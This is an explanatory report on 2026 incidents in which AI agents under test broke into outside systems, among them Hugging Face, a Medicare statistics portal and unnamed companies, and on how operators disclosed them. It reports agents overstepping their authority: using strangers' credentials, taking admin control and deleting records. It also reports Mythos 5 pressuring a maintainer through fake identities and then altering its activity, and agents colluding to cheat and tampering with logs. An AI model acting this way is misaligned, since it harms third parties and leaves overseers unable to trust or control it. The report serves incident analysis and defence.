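*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On either date, the two companies were in touch for at least three days before they understood what had happened. Hugging Face's investigation also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, but it is unclear whether the company had it by July 17. If so, asking OpenAI about the name could have identified the operator three days sooner.

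Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity inside OpenAI's network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

Each company repaired its own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI stopped the test, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face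 access to a restricted program for cybersecurity work, but its announcement does not mention compensation.

### Warnings in May and June

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On May 13, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face user's exposed token. OpenAI had given the agent internet access but not permission to use a stranger's account. On May 26, other agents used six such tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using a shared message board and reaching the internet when they should not have.

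A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responding staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found agents using Artifactory to send messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On July 5, after the server had failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

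OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July break-in, but the agents first used another person's Hugging Face account 68 days before the two companies compared credentials. When the tests resumed, the incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board, although other staff had seen it in use. A monitoring tool has limited use if the people who receive its alerts cannot recognize a serious problem or do not pass it on.

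The hospital could have the same trouble with its agent. If the night staff saw it using an account that belonged to the vendor, they would need the authority to halt it immediately, without waiting for proof that it had damaged the vendor's systems. Halting an internal test by mistake would waste some research time, but halting the agent that keeps clinical systems running might cause an outage.

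### Accounts on other services

On July 28, OpenAI said that on the way to Hugging Face, the agents had also entered four accounts on four services run by other companies. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI had found a few more accounts that agents had entered in other tests, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners.

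A service and its account holder can view the same break-in differently. The agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal says that its platform and the isolation between its customers were "not compromised in any way", although the agents did take control of the customer's application. The customer had not set the application to require a login, which made entry easier, but leaving an application open does not authorize a stranger to take it over.

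An operator may be able to identify the platform but not whose account its agent used. It then has to ask the platform to pass the message on. If the hospital rented its medication server from a data centre and an outside agent entered the server, the operator might notify only the data centre. The hospital should require the data centre to forward security notices immediately, including those about a single customer's machine.

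### Hosted models that refused the forensic work

Hugging Face first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder using leading AI models that other companies offer online. Those models' safety systems blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

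The refusals were understandable, because an investigator who asks a model to explain an attack command may send the same text as an attacker who wants to improve the command. The provider needs another way to tell them apart, such as checking the investigator's organization beforehand. OpenAI's restricted program does this, but Hugging Face joined only after the incident. Hugging Face did not name the providers whose models had refused, so it is not known whether OpenAI's were among them.

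Hugging Face recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, which would make it easier to comply with a TLP:RED or TLP:AMBER label. However, attackers can use a downloadable model just as easily, because there is no provider to refuse their requests.

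Suppose the provider's agent isolates the hospital's medication server and then sends the intruder's commands to a hosted model, which refuses to analyze them. The wards have lost their ordering system, and the agent cannot establish whether it is safe to reconnect the server. The hospital could ask its provider to rehearse with realistic attack logs and to state in the contract which model will be used if the usual one refuses. A small hospital is unlikely to have the hardware for a large model, so the provider would probably have to run the substitute.

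### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organizations, beginning in April. On July 27 it notified the organizations and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published the report on July 30.

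Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The instructions authorized the models to break into systems but did not specify which ones. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted and forbidden systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Either company could also have checked the connections before the tests or watched the logs during them. Anthropic did not say how the companies' contract divided these duties, but it said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

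In August, while collecting transcripts for outside reviewers, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

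| Model | What it entered | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside parties | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | A security company that had run a malicious package the model published | Kept asserting that it was in a simulation |
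| Internal research model | A company unconnected with the test | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In July, Anthropic described stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. The later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Deleted records can be a bigger problem for a host than copied ones, because someone has to find out what is missing and restore it.

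In the Mythos 5 case, the model affected more organizations than it entered. The package was online for about an hour on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, and 15 systems installed and ran it. Anthropic counts one organization because only one of those systems led the model into a company's infrastructure, but the owners of the other 14 had also run code from an operator they knew nothing about. PyPI's own security systems removed the package, and Anthropic told the PyPI team about it later.

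The January case suggests that an operator should give an agent a way to end a task it cannot complete, and someone to notify when it does. If the vendor's agent at the hospital then found the server isolated, it could close its session and alert the vendor's support staff instead of looking for another way in.

### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The break-in happened before the events at Hugging Face, but OpenAI discovered it only after them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on November 23, after a senator requested them.

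OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The task gave the agent a reason to read published statistics, which anyone may read, but did not authorize it to read the program files behind them. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to".

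By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion internally, after a search of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The company wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. It offered to brief the agency and supply evidence.

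The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and it then moved slowly through the government:

| Australian date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI's email arrives |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Security staff find it in their daily check of the inbox |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate |
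| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been informed |
| September 22 | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details |

The last date and the notice to the directorate come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the inbox was checked daily. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability" and used a channel suited to flaws that nobody has exploited, although its own agent had already exploited this one. Phoning the operations centre and reporting the intrusion first would probably have got a faster response.

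Services Australia also contributed to the delay. On September 10 it was offered a briefing, but it took 12 days to contact OpenAI, although its staff began checking and securing the portal before then. The operator had logs of what the agent had done, and asking for them early could have shortened the investigation.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the intrusion in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and the case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027. The released messages show officials had also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before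 the government was ready.

OpenAI apologized and offered money for cyber defences and a local response task force, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He conceded that the company had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Altman did not attend. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) contrasts his absence with the company's contrite tone.

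### An agent that pressured a maintainer

AISI evaluates new models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* explains that its cybersecurity tests deliberately give models access to the open internet and disable some safety filters. Between July 25 and 28, AISI ran 122 attempts at two challenges and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

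In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI discovered the activity when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and it found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI treated the case as "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

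AISI intentionally gave the model internet access, whereas Anthropic's tests were online because of a misunderstanding. The access AISI provided let the model reach the maintainer, but did not authorize it to deceive anyone. A host can let an outside agent use a channel and still forbid some uses of it, as the hospital does when it lets the vendor connect only to install patches.

The maintainer's right to refuse the code prevented the damage. That protection would have been weaker if the project had accepted any change that enough accounts supported, because the agent could have supplied the accounts. The hospital faces a similar risk if it lets its agents act on approvals sent by email. An approval to isolate the medication server should come from an account that the hospital has tied to a particular person. The maintainer had no way to know that the pressure came from a government test,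 so could not have asked AISI to stop it.

### Notification delays compared

The table gives the time from an agent's entry to the operator's first notice. For Hugging Face, the time runs from the entry into the company's production systems, not from the earlier use of its customers' accounts.

| Case | Entry | Operator identified it | Operator notified the host | Entry to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
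| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's cases from the July review | April | July 24 | July 27 | 88 to 117 days |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | August or later | More than 180 days |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | 83 days |

Bot Mutiny gives a gap of 84 days for the Medicare portal, counting from the intrusion on June 18, universal time, to the email on September 10, Australian time. With both events in Australian time, the gap was a few hours short of 83 days.

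Most of Anthropic's delay in sending notices passed before it knew what had happened. It sent them three days after finding the three cases, a period that included a weekend. Closer monitoring would therefore have shortened the delay more than a faster notification procedure. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare intrusion and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A rule requiring preliminary notice within a day of discovery could have removed nearly all of those 29 days.

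OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the Australian agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In July it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, which shows that it could move faster. Hugging Face had already gone public, and OpenAI needed its help to cancel those credentials. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Australian intrusion, so the company had less immediate need to make contact. The host had more to gain from an early warning, because it could have closed the flaw before someone else used it.

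AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the agents' last unsanctioned actions. The table omits this case because the maintainer dealt directly with the agent's false identities and knew without a notice that someone was pushing the code, although a notice would have identified the operator.

Incident-reporting laws do little to shorten these delays. The EU's NIS2 directive requires a 24-hour warning, but from the organization that suffered the incident. If the hospital can't tell from its logs that an agent has entered, it can't report the incident until the operator tells it. The two organizations that Anthropic reached on July 27 were in that position.

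### The operators' explanations

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led agents astray. The combination looks less rare in OpenAI's own timeline, where agents had received impossible tasks and exchanged messages in May, and some had reached the internet by the end of that month. The Medicare intrusion is even harder to explain this way, because that agent was researching health spending and had not been told to hack anything.

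Fortune's later article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) counts 19 cases that OpenAI had published by October 16, most of them from May or June. The cases cover misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents in general, so 19 is not the number of outside organizations the agents entered. But the list suggests that the company's problems that spring went beyond one cybersecurity test.

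OpenAI also argues that its ordinary safeguards make a large difference. In tests after the incident, it found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This should reassure companies that use OpenAI's released products more than it reassures outside hosts, since the agents that entered Hugging Face were running without those safeguards.

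Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents after further work. In July it wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, because Claude had believed its targets were simulated. Security experts interviewed in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) accepted that the test setup had failed but thought the larger lesson was about identity and access controls. By August 31, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

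For the later assessment, Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which Anthropic had praised in July for stopping, continued its attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

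Opus 4.7 responded differently. It already knew its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A host might therefore deter some agents by posting a clear notice of who may use a system and whom to contact. The result comes from reruns of one incident, and Mythos 5's behaviour suggests a notice alone would not stop every model.

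Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence in its four cases. That finding does not cover AISI's test, in which the same Mythos 5 model altered its earlier activity after a challenge. Anthropic said it would assess AISI's transcripts separately.

Newer models have done better in simulated versions of these incidents. In one of Anthropic's replications, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% would be far too high for an agent with access to a hospital's systems. Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic favours the training explanation and has some evidence for it, but it also found that the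 newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour on a real server could therefore be better or worse.

### Who checked the operators' accounts

Most of what is known comes from the organizations whose agents entered the outside systems. The Hugging Face case is the best documented because Hugging Face published its own account before it knew who operated the agent, and the operator's account agrees with it on the main facts. In Australia, released emails let outsiders check when officials learned of the intrusion, but the claim that no patient records were accessed originated in OpenAI's review of its own agent. Anthropic has not named the organizations that Claude entered, so they have not publicly given their own accounts. Anthropic did release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which lets other researchers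 examine the model's reasoning.

The number of published cases is also a poor way to compare developers. Anthropic found its cases by searching for them, and a company that has not searched may have nothing to disclose. Even a large search can miss something, as Anthropic's first one did.

OpenAI hired outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to help its lawyers and check its findings. It also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

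The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation*, adds that agents had tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate. These findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the investigators were independent. But OpenAI had limited the review to July 7 to 13, which excluded the warnings in May and June, the decision on June 27 to let the test continue, and the contacts with Hugging Face after July 16.

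A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that legislation should compel it after serious incidents. The investigation established a good deal about the agents' behaviour in six days, so the criticism applies more to its scope than to the quality of the work. An investigator with legal powers could also question the host and the owners of the other accounts, who had no part in setting the terms.

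METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic still entered into it voluntarily. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four cases.
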